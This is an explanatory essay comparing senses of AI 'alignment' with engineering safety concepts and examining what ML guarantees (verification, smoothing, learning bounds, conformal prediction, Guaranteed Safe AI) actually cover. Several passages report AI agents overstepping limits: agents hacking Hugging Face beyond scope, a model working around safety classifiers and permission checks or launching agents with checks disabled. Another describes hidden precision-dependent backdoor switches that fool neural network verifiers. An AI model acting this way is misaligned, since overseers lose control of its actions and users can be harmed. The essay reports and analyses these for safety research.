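In machine learning, alignment means that a system's behaviour or goals match what some person or group intends or values. Engineering has no exact equivalent. The nearest ideas are requirements, which state what a system has to do, and validation, which checks whether a system built to those requirements is what its users need. Researchers and developers have used "alignment" in at least four senses since 2014, and whether an aligned system is also safe depends partly on which sense they mean.

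### From human values to test results

The oldest of the four is agreement with human values. In *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the website Edge.org, Russell (2014) asked fellow computer scientists to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. He compared a machine with a badly chosen objective to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted. Russell later told Noema magazine, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of values to put into machines. Researchers therefore had a general aim but no list of values to test a system against.

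At about the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted "alignment" as a more neutral replacement for its earlier term, "Friendly AI". The institute used it to mean the whole technical problem of making very powerful systems safe and steerable. By 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano was using the word more narrowly. He called this narrower sense "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). A system is aligned in this sense if "it's trying to do what we want it to do".

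Christiano's definition concerns what an assistant is "trying" to do, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose an assistant believes that its operator likes apples and buys her some, but she prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned but mistaken. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Some readers objected that this definition put urgent problems, such as helping people work out what they value, outside alignment and so made them look less important.

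In the third sense, alignment is a stage of training. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces this sense through methods that developers published in 2022 and 2023. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation learns from the comparisons without the second model, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the feedback. Alignment in this sense is something a company does to a model, and the model can still behave badly afterwards. Chua, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, list alignment as one of five areas of safety, alongside data, models, prompts and scale.

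The newest sense comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the alignment assessment covers how readily the model cooperates with misuse, ignores explicit constraints or falsely claims to have finished a task. In June, Anthropic had also reported on invented facts and flattery under the heading of alignment. An engineer would probably count both as matters of reliability.

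OpenAI puts more weight on whether a model does things nobody authorised. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes misaligned behaviour in coding tasks as going beyond the user's intent, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra "better aligned" because it more often respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. METR, an independent evaluator, similarly rates incidents in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) by how far an agent knowingly overreached and how much it deceived people.

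The earlier senses remained in use alongside these later ones. In November 2026, Großmann still began with human intentions and values. A reader who sees "aligned" in a paper has to work out from context whether it describes a goal, a motive, a training method or a test result.

Test results can also improve while the estimated risk rises. According to *Overview*, a guide to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, destructive actions had fallen to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. It describes the model as both Anthropic's best-aligned and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In September, Anthropic found less misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, but because of recent incidents it raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing a catastrophe from "very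 low" to "low".

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "our most aligned model" and gives a test result in support. When faced with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A review on the forum LessWrong, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, objects more bluntly to any general claim about alignment that rests on tests of everyday tasks. The objection is fair, since good conduct in ordinary work is weak evidence of how a model will behave in rare situations where much more is at stake.

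### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the AI community has confused safety with something else that engineers already had a name for. Her paper, which came out through the security firm Trail of Bits and reappeared as a preprint in 2026, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour agree with human values, which in practice means that the system meets somebody's intent.
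2. A statement of the functions that would satisfy stakeholders' intent or needs is a system requirement, so value alignment is one type of system requirement.
3. Safety is about preventing harm to people, the environment or assets, and a system can cause such harm while it meets its requirements.
4. Alignment is therefore not enough for safety, and nobody should treat it as a subset of safety either.

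Her example is a driverless car that has to turn at the next junction. The system requirement is that the car "shall position itself in the appropriate lane". The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the car is doing 10 metres per second and pulls in front of a driver doing 15. If she brakes at exactly the limit until she matches the car's speed, she gets 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres closer to it. If she also takes a second to react, she gets another 5 metres closer, so with a gap of less than 11.25 metres she has to brake harder than the limit or hit the car. The car satisfies the system requirement whatever the gap, because it ends up in the correct lane.

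Khlaaf writes that the confusion has let developers "abdicate safety" by treating a system as safe if it does what they meant it to do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up her criticism and adds that "value alignment" still has no agreed meaning.

### Where the premises hold

Alignment means meeting intent only roughly. The assistant that bought apples was aligned in Christiano's sense but did not deliver what its operator wanted. A system might also meet every requirement without being aligned, if it does so only while it expects someone to check.

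Calling alignment a type of requirement also overlooks that people often write requirements that differ from what they want. Midas clearly asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he got exactly that, but it wasn't what he really wanted. Russell's sense of alignment concerns this difference, which engineers look for during validation.

Khlaaf's strongest claim is that a system can meet its requirements and still do harm. Carmakers needed ISO 21448 for this reason. But her contrast between requirements and safety is less sharp than it looks, because the braking limit is also a requirement. Once the limit is in the specification, a car that forces another driver to brake hard violates it. The requirement to make the turn comes from what passengers want, while the braking limit comes from asking who could get hurt.

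Khlaaf also calls alignment measures "subjective at best", but this does not distinguish them from safety, because Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by the current values of society. The relevant difference is whose values count. A requirement usually reflects the needs of the people who order or use a product, while a safety assessment must also consider people who do neither, such as a cyclist in the lane next to a driverless car.

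Khlaaf argues that a risk assessment is necessary however good the developers' intent is. It would therefore still be needed if they intended their systems to spare the cyclist too. Developers who tell a car to be considerate still need to find out how hard other people can safely brake, how often the car will misjudge a gap, and what will happen when it does.

Großmann adds that a system with the right values can still contribute to harm when nobody has the relevant facts. In one example, an AI system helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind, which everyone involved reasonably believes to be harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes useful for making a weapon. A system that satisfied everyone's values in every outcome would impose no risk that people rejected, so in theory alignment would then amount to safety.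 But someone would still have to do the hazard analysis to show that a real system came close to this.

Khlaaf's last step, that alignment is not a subset of safety, is correct but easy to overstate, because the two fields overlap, though neither contains the other. Khlaaf describes safety functions as making a hazardous event less frequent or less damaging. Developers use "alignment" for training a model to refuse requests for nerve agents, which fits that description, and also for training it to give shorter answers, which does not.

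### Goals that nobody specified

Many alignment researchers worry more about systems that pursue goals nobody gave them than about systems that do as they are told. Khlaaf's argument focuses on systems that follow instructions, but her definition of safety can also cover systems with unintended goals, because it includes "failures arising in an attempt to meet said intent". She also observes that a machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A goal that emerged in training against the developers' wishes would then be a systematic failure, and preventing it would be safety work in her sense.

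Engineers would still find misalignment an unusual failure, because a misaligned system may look for a way past other safeguards, which a stuck valve does not do. If a system can work around a safeguard, the two do not fail independently. Großmann describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their intended scope, but one of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

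*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what it will not do "even when pushed", including in untested conditions. Safety engineers would recognise this conclusion. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a system failed are more informative than its benchmark score of 99.9%.

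However, the agents in the Hugging Face incident were using forbidden means to pursue an assigned task, not a goal of their own. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found similar behaviour. To finish the user's task, the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. Khlaaf's framework handles such cases quite well, because somebody can write a requirement that forbids the means and test for violations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* goes further and attributes accidents to basic choices about design, data and computing resources rather than to unforeseen behaviour. This is a useful corrective, but a poor design choice and a surprising response from the model can both contribute to the same accident.

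### Alignment beside verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. The driverless car shows how verification, validation, ISO 21448 and Christiano's definition differ.

| Concept | What it compares | A failure in the driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The system with its written requirements | The car misses the lane it needs for the turn |
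| Validation | The specified system with what its users need | The car reaches every lane correctly but so slowly that commuters stop using it |
| ISO 21448 | The intended function with the risk that remains when nothing malfunctions | The car changes lane as designed and forces a cyclist to brake hard |
| Alignment (Christiano) | What the system is trying to do with what its operator wants | The car takes detours because longer trips earned more reward in training |

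Validation is the engineering concept closest to alignment, since both concern what people need or want, beyond what is written in the requirements. But validation is an activity whose result people can record, while alignment in Russell's or Christiano's sense is a property that a system may have whether or not anyone has checked. A validation team can work entirely from behaviour, checking whether commuters get what they need from a car without knowing what the car is trying to do.

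ISO 21448 and alignment research both cover systems that fail when no part has malfunctioned, but they count different failures. A radar pulse that produces no return is an insufficiency under ISO 21448, but Christiano would regard it as a limit of the car's abilities rather than of its intentions. The car's detours are misalignment even if nobody gets hurt, but they would fall outside ISO 21448 unless they added to the risk.

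Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never cause any. If people decide what they intended only after something has gone wrong, they can call almost any failure misalignment. Großmann therefore wants them to set the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. This makes alignment testable but also brings it closer to verification. Anthropic already has such a target in its "constitution", which sets out the values it wants Claude's behaviour to reflect. A safety engineer would still investigate harm that Großmann doesn't count as misalignment, because an accident that nobody could have foreseen shows what the next hazard analysis should cover.

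### A harmful instruction, faithfully followed

Suppose a company sells an electric heater through a website with a chatbot. The company knows that the heater sometimes overheats. It instructs the chatbot to tell customers that they can leave the heater on overnight, and not to mention the reports of overheating. The chatbot follows these instructions, and a customer's bedroom catches fire.

| Judged by | Verdict | Reason |
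|---|---|---|
| Human values (Russell) | Not aligned | Few people would accept a lie that puts sleeping customers in danger |
| The operator's wishes (Christiano) | Aligned with the company | The chatbot is trying to do what the company wants |
| The training step | No verdict | The chatbot went through the training, whatever it did afterwards |
| OpenAI's test of authorised scope | Passes | The chatbot did only what the company authorised |
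| Anthropic's alignment measures | Not aligned | The chatbot followed a harmful instruction and told a lie |
| Verification | Passes | Its answers match its written instructions |
| Validation | Depends on whose needs count | The company got the chatbot it wanted, but customers needed true answers |
| ISO 21448, applied by analogy | Hazardous without a malfunction | The specification itself creates the danger |
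| Guide 51 | Unsafe, unless something else keeps the risk tolerable | A heat cut-out in the heater might prevent the fire |

Anthropic's June assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 measures "harmful-system-prompt susceptibility", the tendency to obey harmful standing instructions from the business that runs the service. Anthropic would therefore count it in the chatbot's favour if it refused to lie, but under Christiano's definition the chatbot would no longer be aligned with the company. It might be aligned with the customer instead, so his definition can't be applied until someone specifies who the operator is.

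Even a single evaluator's criteria can give conflicting results for the chatbot. METR would find no overreach, because the chatbot stayed within its instructions, but METR's examples of deceptive behaviour include lying to users. OpenAI would probably object to the chatbot's answers too, but in the overview of the Astra card it mostly reports the handling of harmful requests separately from alignment. A shop owner could be comparing two models that are both called well aligned when one developer means that its model obeys instructions and the other means that its model is willing to refuse them.

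The chatbot's honesty matters least under Guide 51, because an assessor would ask how often fires would start. A reliable cut-out might make the product acceptably safe even though the chatbot lies, whereas honest answers alone might not, because some customers never ask.

### What 281 papers align models to

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined how often researchers state what they are aligning a model to. They searched about 37,000 entries published between 2022 and 5 August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing. They kept the 1,089 that matched at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "value" or "preferences", then removed groups of papers on other subjects, which left 790. Three master's students read the titles and abstracts of these papers and judged that 497 were about alignment and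 that 291 of those had a social side. Excluding the ten that went beyond text left 281.

The students then labelled each paper's target, meaning the behaviour the model was meant to have. A paper could have several labels. The most common was "underspecified", given to the 69 papers, about a quarter, whose abstracts had no clear target. "Safety" came next with 62, followed by culture with 33. Humour and the length of answers had one paper each, which supports Khlaaf's point that alignment is not a subset of safety.

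The first-place ranking of "underspecified" is less certain than the general finding. Dönmez and Falenska counted toxicity (nine papers) separately from safety. If they had merged the two, safety could have reached 71 papers and ranked first. After a round of discussion, the students showed good agreement on whether a paper concerned alignment and whether it had a social side. Dönmez and Falenska reported no agreement figure for the targets, so a few different labeling decisions could also have changed the order.

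A paper with an "underspecified" abstract may still define its target in the body. Dönmez and Falenska partly addressed this by reading some of the papers closely, including all those in the groups on values, morals and culture. In those groups, they found papers that used "values" for anything from survey answers to patterns inside a model. The review also leaves out 206 papers on purely technical alignment and everything published outside the archive, so the one-quarter share does not apply to alignment research in general.

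A separate sorting of the 281 papers by vocabulary put 75 in groups about learning from preferences and 32 in the group about safety against harmful use. In the preference papers, people's ratings usually replace a stated value. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that authors who have measured only preferences should not write "human values" unless they can justify inferring values from preferences. They also ask authors to state which behaviour they want, which values or norms justify it, and whose judgements the data represent.

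## What a guarantee covers

In machine learning papers, a guarantee is a statement proved to hold under listed assumptions, sometimes only with a stated probability. Researchers can sometimes prove that a system does what it should if they specify exactly what that is. Unlike a manufacturer's guarantee, a guarantee of this kind doesn't entitle anyone to a repair or refund. If an assumption turns out to be false, readers no longer know whether the statement is true.

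Every guarantee of the mathematical kind fits a form with five parts:

- the statement, for example that two roads never have green at the same time;
- the object it describes, such as a program or a network;
- the inputs or situations it covers;
- the probability with which it holds;
- the assumptions behind it.

The proof about the traffic lights covered every run of the controller's program with certainty. It assumed that the hardware runs the program correctly and that the lamps show the signals the program sets. A burnt-out lamp violates the second assumption, whereas the slow cyclist was in danger because the statement that was proved was too weak.

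The table fills in the form for four kinds of guarantee that are common in machine learning.

| Kind | Statement | Object | Inputs | Probability | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The label stays the same | A network that calculates with exact numbers | Every input close to one chosen input | Certain | The network in use behaves like the exact one |
| Randomized smoothing | The label stays the same | A classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of its input | Every input within a calculated distance of one chosen input | As close to certain as the tester wants | The noise is truly random |
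| Learning bound | The error rate is below a limit | A model, or one picked from a fixed list | A population of cases, on average | Often 95%, over the choice of test cases | The test cases are independent draws from that population |
| Conformal prediction | A set of answers contains the right one | A model with a calibrated threshold | The next case, on average | Often 90% | The next case comes from the same source as the calibration cases |

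### The network on paper and the network in use

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a region. The usual property is robustness, which means that every image that differs from a chosen image by at most a small amount gets the same label. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define the two standard tests of a verifier in *No Soundness in the Real World*. It is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can approve a network that lacks the property. For example, a verifier that always answered "true" would be complete but dangerous, because it would approve every network. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since one that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

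The soundness proofs for existing verifiers apply to an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, the usual format for careful calculation, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer can't store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The same sum gives 1 when the order is 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. A network adds thousands of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images the computer processes at once, and that can vary between runs.

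Szász and colleagues fooled verifiers by adding a few neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. The neurons calculate a sum whose result differs between computing environments, and a hidden switch uses the difference to make the network's answers wrong. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at 64-bit precision and 0.11% at 32-bit precision. Another, on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

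Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on the altered networks. All eight missed the switch that depends on precision. Of the three switches that depend on the order of addition, all eight caught the easiest and missed the hardest. None of the environments tested triggered the hardest one, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, since nobody can list every order that a complex system might use.

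The error is in the object, the second part of the form. Each proof applied to the ideal network, but users run a different one. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the result would still apply to the ideal network.

These switches exist only if a dishonest builder puts them in. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually moves the outputs by a tiny amount, which matters only where two labels are nearly tied. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gives an efficient way to search an ordinary trained network for inputs that disprove a verifier's robustness claims. Still, a company that verifies its own network loses little protection, while a customer who relies on a verifier to catch a malicious supplier loses most of it.

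One remedy is for the verifier to use the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the computer that will run the network. This works if that computer always does the calculation the same way. The guarantee then covers one installation, and changing the graphics processor or a software library could invalidate it.

### A label that holds within a radius

Formal verifiers also scale poorly to large networks. When *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presented randomized smoothing as an alternative, exact methods had not worked on networks larger than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates. Randomized smoothing doesn't analyse the network. It runs any classifier f on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the label that f gives most often. This procedure is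 a new classifier, g, and the guarantee applies to g.

Suppose that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and that f labels a noisy copy of the image "stop sign" with probability at least p, which is more than one half. An attacker changes the image by a distance s, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With two possible labels, the largest s that cannot change g's answer follows in four steps:

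1. Many different classifiers would say "stop sign" with probability p around the original image. Cohen and colleagues show that the one most vulnerable to the attacker's change has a flat boundary at right angles to it, with "stop sign" on the near side and the other label on the far side.
2. Along the direction of the change, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. For the near side to have probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.
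3. After the change, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − s away, so the probability of "stop sign" has dropped to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability.
4. This is still above one half, and g still answers "stop sign", as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326 and R is about 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by a distance of 1, "stop sign" keeps at least 63% of the vote, and at 1.16 its share could fall to half. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a distance of 1 can turn one black pixel white or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. Nobody could prove a larger radius from p and σ alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond R.

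Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network either, so the tester estimates it by sampling. The 3/n rule that bounded a model's failures over 500 prompts also applies here. If the tester fixes the label in advance and all 300 noisy copies receive it, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. More samples allow higher confidence, but the confidence never reaches 100%.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The smoothed classifier gave the right label, and provably kept that label within a radius of 0.5, for 49% of the test images. For a radius of 3, it did so for 12%. Larger radii need more noise, which also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 44% between those two settings.

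The guarantee is that the label will not change near one input, whether or not the label is correct. If f labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 99% of the noisy copies, the wrong label gets the same radius of 1.16. The ImageNet figures count only correct labels, but this was possible because the researchers already had the answers, which are not available to a car on the road. The radius also leaves out many changes that a person would hardly notice, such as slightly dimmer light, because a small change in every pixel adds up to a large distance. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the car brakes for the sign.

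### Error rates with a confidence level

Learning bounds cover a whole population of cases instead of the neighbourhood of one. The simplest applies to a model that is already fixed before testing. If the tester draws n cases independently from the population, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A model that got 2% of the cases wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 3.2%, with 95% confidence. Theorists call such results "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to the margin.

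The 95% is a property of the method. If many teams each drew their own test cases, at most about one in twenty would get a bound below the true error rate, and no team could tell from its own results whether its bound was too low.

The bound also changes if the developer picks the model after seeing the results. The model that scores best out of 1,000 on a given test may have done so just by luck. To allow for this, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among all 1,000, which raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 points.

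*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes a system that handles intensive care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a heart rhythm that can kill. Of the 5,037 alarms in the study's data, 71% were false. The system keeps each alarm, silences it or leaves it for review. The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the alarms it silences are genuine.

Syed and Yasaei considered 885 combinations of thresholds for deciding when to silence an alarm, and divided the allowed chance of error among them. A single rule fixed in advance could be certified as meeting the 5% limit after silencing 59 alarms, if none were genuine. With 885 candidates, a rule needs 191 silenced alarms, again with none genuine. When they chose a rule on one part of their data and tested it on another, the 885 candidates produced a certified rule in only 1 of 15 runs. Using the first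 part of the data to choose a shorter list of candidates raised this to 8. When they instead took the most permissive threshold whose observed rate was within 5%, without correcting for the number of candidates, its rate on new data exceeded the limit in 10 of 15 runs.

Three versions of the system, which differed only in their random starting point, each silenced roughly 260 of the 482 alarms in the published test set. The set contained 137 genuine alarms, and each version silenced between one and three of them.

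The limit applies to the share of silenced alarms that are genuine. A doctor would probably ask instead about the share of genuine alarms that the system silences. With a looser limit of 10%, the system silenced 10,138 alarms over all the repeated runs, of which 690 were genuine. Those 690 were 6.8% of the silenced alarms, which is within the limit, but 16% of all the genuine alarms. Syed and Yasaei point this out and ask readers to judge the method at the 5% limit, where the system silenced 2.4% of the genuine alarms.

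Syed and Yasaei also acknowledge that the weakest assumption, that the alarms are independent, does not hold. The 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings, and alarms from the same recording share a patient and a monitor. When they repeated the analysis by resampling whole recordings, the same rules qualified, but they do not present this as a second guarantee.

The paper lists "A safety guarantee for VT-alarm suppression" as its first contribution. An appendix reports that Syed and Yasaei audited a draft before submission and found that its "safety guarantee" was a fixed sentence in a report template, and that the log of the actual run contradicted it. The template printed the sentence whatever the calculation found, so readers of the draft could not have spotted the problem from the sentence alone. The audit also found that the draft's method of selecting a rule did not control the risk.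 Syed and Yasaei corrected both problems, and their reporting code now stops with an error if a value is missing.

Even the corrected guarantee covers only the silencing of genuine alarms, not harm to patients, which also depends on how soon a nurse would notice the arrhythmia without the alarm. Syed and Yasaei write that nothing in the paper is validated for bedside use.

### Ninety per cent on average

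In 6% of the alarm cases, the monitor had no usable signal from the patient's pulse or blood pressure. At the 5% limit, the system silenced 213 alarms in this group, and 16 of them (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present. The guarantee still held because it limits the rate over all silenced alarms together.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. It gives a set of answers that should contain the right one, such as a list of possible diagnoses for a scan. Suppose a hospital has 99 scans with known diagnoses and wants its lists to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. For each scan, it calculates a score for how badly the true diagnosis fits the model's prediction, and it uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new scan comes from the same source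 as the others, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the list includes that diagnosis 90 times in 100. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model gives longer lists.

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose nine-tenths of the patients are adults, for whom the lists contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and the rest are children, for whom they contain it 45% of the time. Overall coverage is

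0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90.

The hospital's claim of 90% coverage is true, and for a child the list is wrong more often than right.

Specialists know that a guarantee can hold on average without holding for each kind of case. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be uneven between groups and that an unusual batch of data could lead to misses on nearly all future cases. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) cautions that the average guarantee is "easy to confuse" with a guarantee for each kind of case.

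A guarantee for each individual input would be better, but *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) repeats the standard result that this is generally impossible with finite data without assumptions about how the data are distributed. A crude way for the hospital to get 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients is to aim for 99% overall. Even if children are a tenth of the patients and every miss falls on them, 90% of the children are still covered. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) rejects this solution because the sets become too wide to be of much use.

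The same paper gives an example of how little coverage can mean. A program that randomly lists every possible diagnosis 90% of the time and none the other 10% has exactly 90% coverage for adults, for children and for every patient, but a doctor can learn nothing about a patient from its output.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a compromise in which developers specify in advance which groups or kinds of variation the guarantee should cover. They then have to decide which groups matter, as Koopman and Widen did when they wanted a separate limit on pedestrian deaths. Developers also need to check how coverage varies in practice. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this "a key missing piece" and provides software to measure it.

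### Guaranteed Safe AI

The four kinds of guarantee so far concern a model's output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what the output does to the world. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
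- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a driverless car, the world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and traffic law. While driving, the car would check whether the assumptions about its operational design domain still hold, and switch to a simpler backup system if they do not.

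Dalrymple and colleagues do not use "safety" in the strict sense of formal methods. They want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. This is close to Guide 51's idea of tolerable risk. Their proposal therefore requires more than a guarantee that a label stays the same or that a list contains the right answer. They grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative result, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and they count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees.

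The most common objection is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, that the approach only moves the problem from trusting that the AI is safe to trusting that the world model is accurate. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

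The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that world models learned from data can break physical laws and that their errors build up over time. *AI and World Models* (2026) supports the idea of a provably safe guardrail but argues that the guardrail must also model human society, since the unforeseen effects of AI are as much social as physical.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof based on it supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system stays safe for n steps. If ε is one in 10,000 and each step takes a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.4% over a minute, 70% over an hour and about 0.02% over a day. To support even the SIL 3 upper limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the developers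 can estimate ε only by testing, they face the limits on testing that Butler and Finelli described.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, gives a second reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. It might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. She suggests that someone could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none of them lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

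Caution can make systems less useful in other settings too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people, who are hard to predict, with a model that allows every behaviour in some broad set. If a car must be safe whatever a pedestrian at the kerb does next, it may have to pass at walking pace. A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models of this kind can be sound and still yield useful conclusions about AI. The same commenter approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but thinks monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too harsh, since a monitor checks the assumptions behind a proof, which the proof itself cannot verify.

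Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a model accurate enough for an attacker to make one plan work may not be accurate enough to rule out every harmful plan, as a guarantee requires.

Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so critics can dispute specific ones. But people using other approaches do not usually call their results guarantees. Another commenter on the same post, who works on the approach and sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, concedes that "guaranteed" is the wrong word for such a layer.

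Part of the dispute is about how much the supporters promise. One critic took them to expect failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm. The paper supports this reading, though someone who saw only the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" could understandably interpret it as the critic did.

### Writing down what counts as harm

The specification is difficult for other reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the person and the world that the specification would have to capture. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful is no easier, because the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number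 of complaints, might track harm closely until a system starts to optimise for that measure.

They answer that specifications are often easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but "the car does not hit anyone" has a fairly clear meaning. Engineers also usually define safety at the level of the whole system. Ammann adds that developers can list the states a system must avoid in one setting without formalising everything people value. In one design, an advanced AI controls the system only while a simple backup could still bring it back to a safe state, so the proof only has to cover the next few moments.

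These answers suit power grids and supply chains better than conversation. Ammann accepts this and writes that the approach is not promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify formally. The approach therefore offers little for the chatbots whose refusal rates other researchers measure.

A specification for a machine that makes DNA can be provable and still leave people to decide which sequences are safe. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, replied under Ammann's post that he had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. That is much more realistic to prove, and valuable if a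 rogue AI might try to use the machine. But the proof doesn't check the board's judgment about biology. If the board permits a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will be able to make it without violating the guarantee.

### When proofs become cheap

Proofs about software used to take so much skilled labour that few projects could produce them. Ammann's example is seL4, an operating system core with a full formal proof. In 2026, AI systems write long proofs that a computer then checks step by step. The reader does not have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning, because the checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people. A guarantee now takes far less labour for any statement that somebody can express formally.

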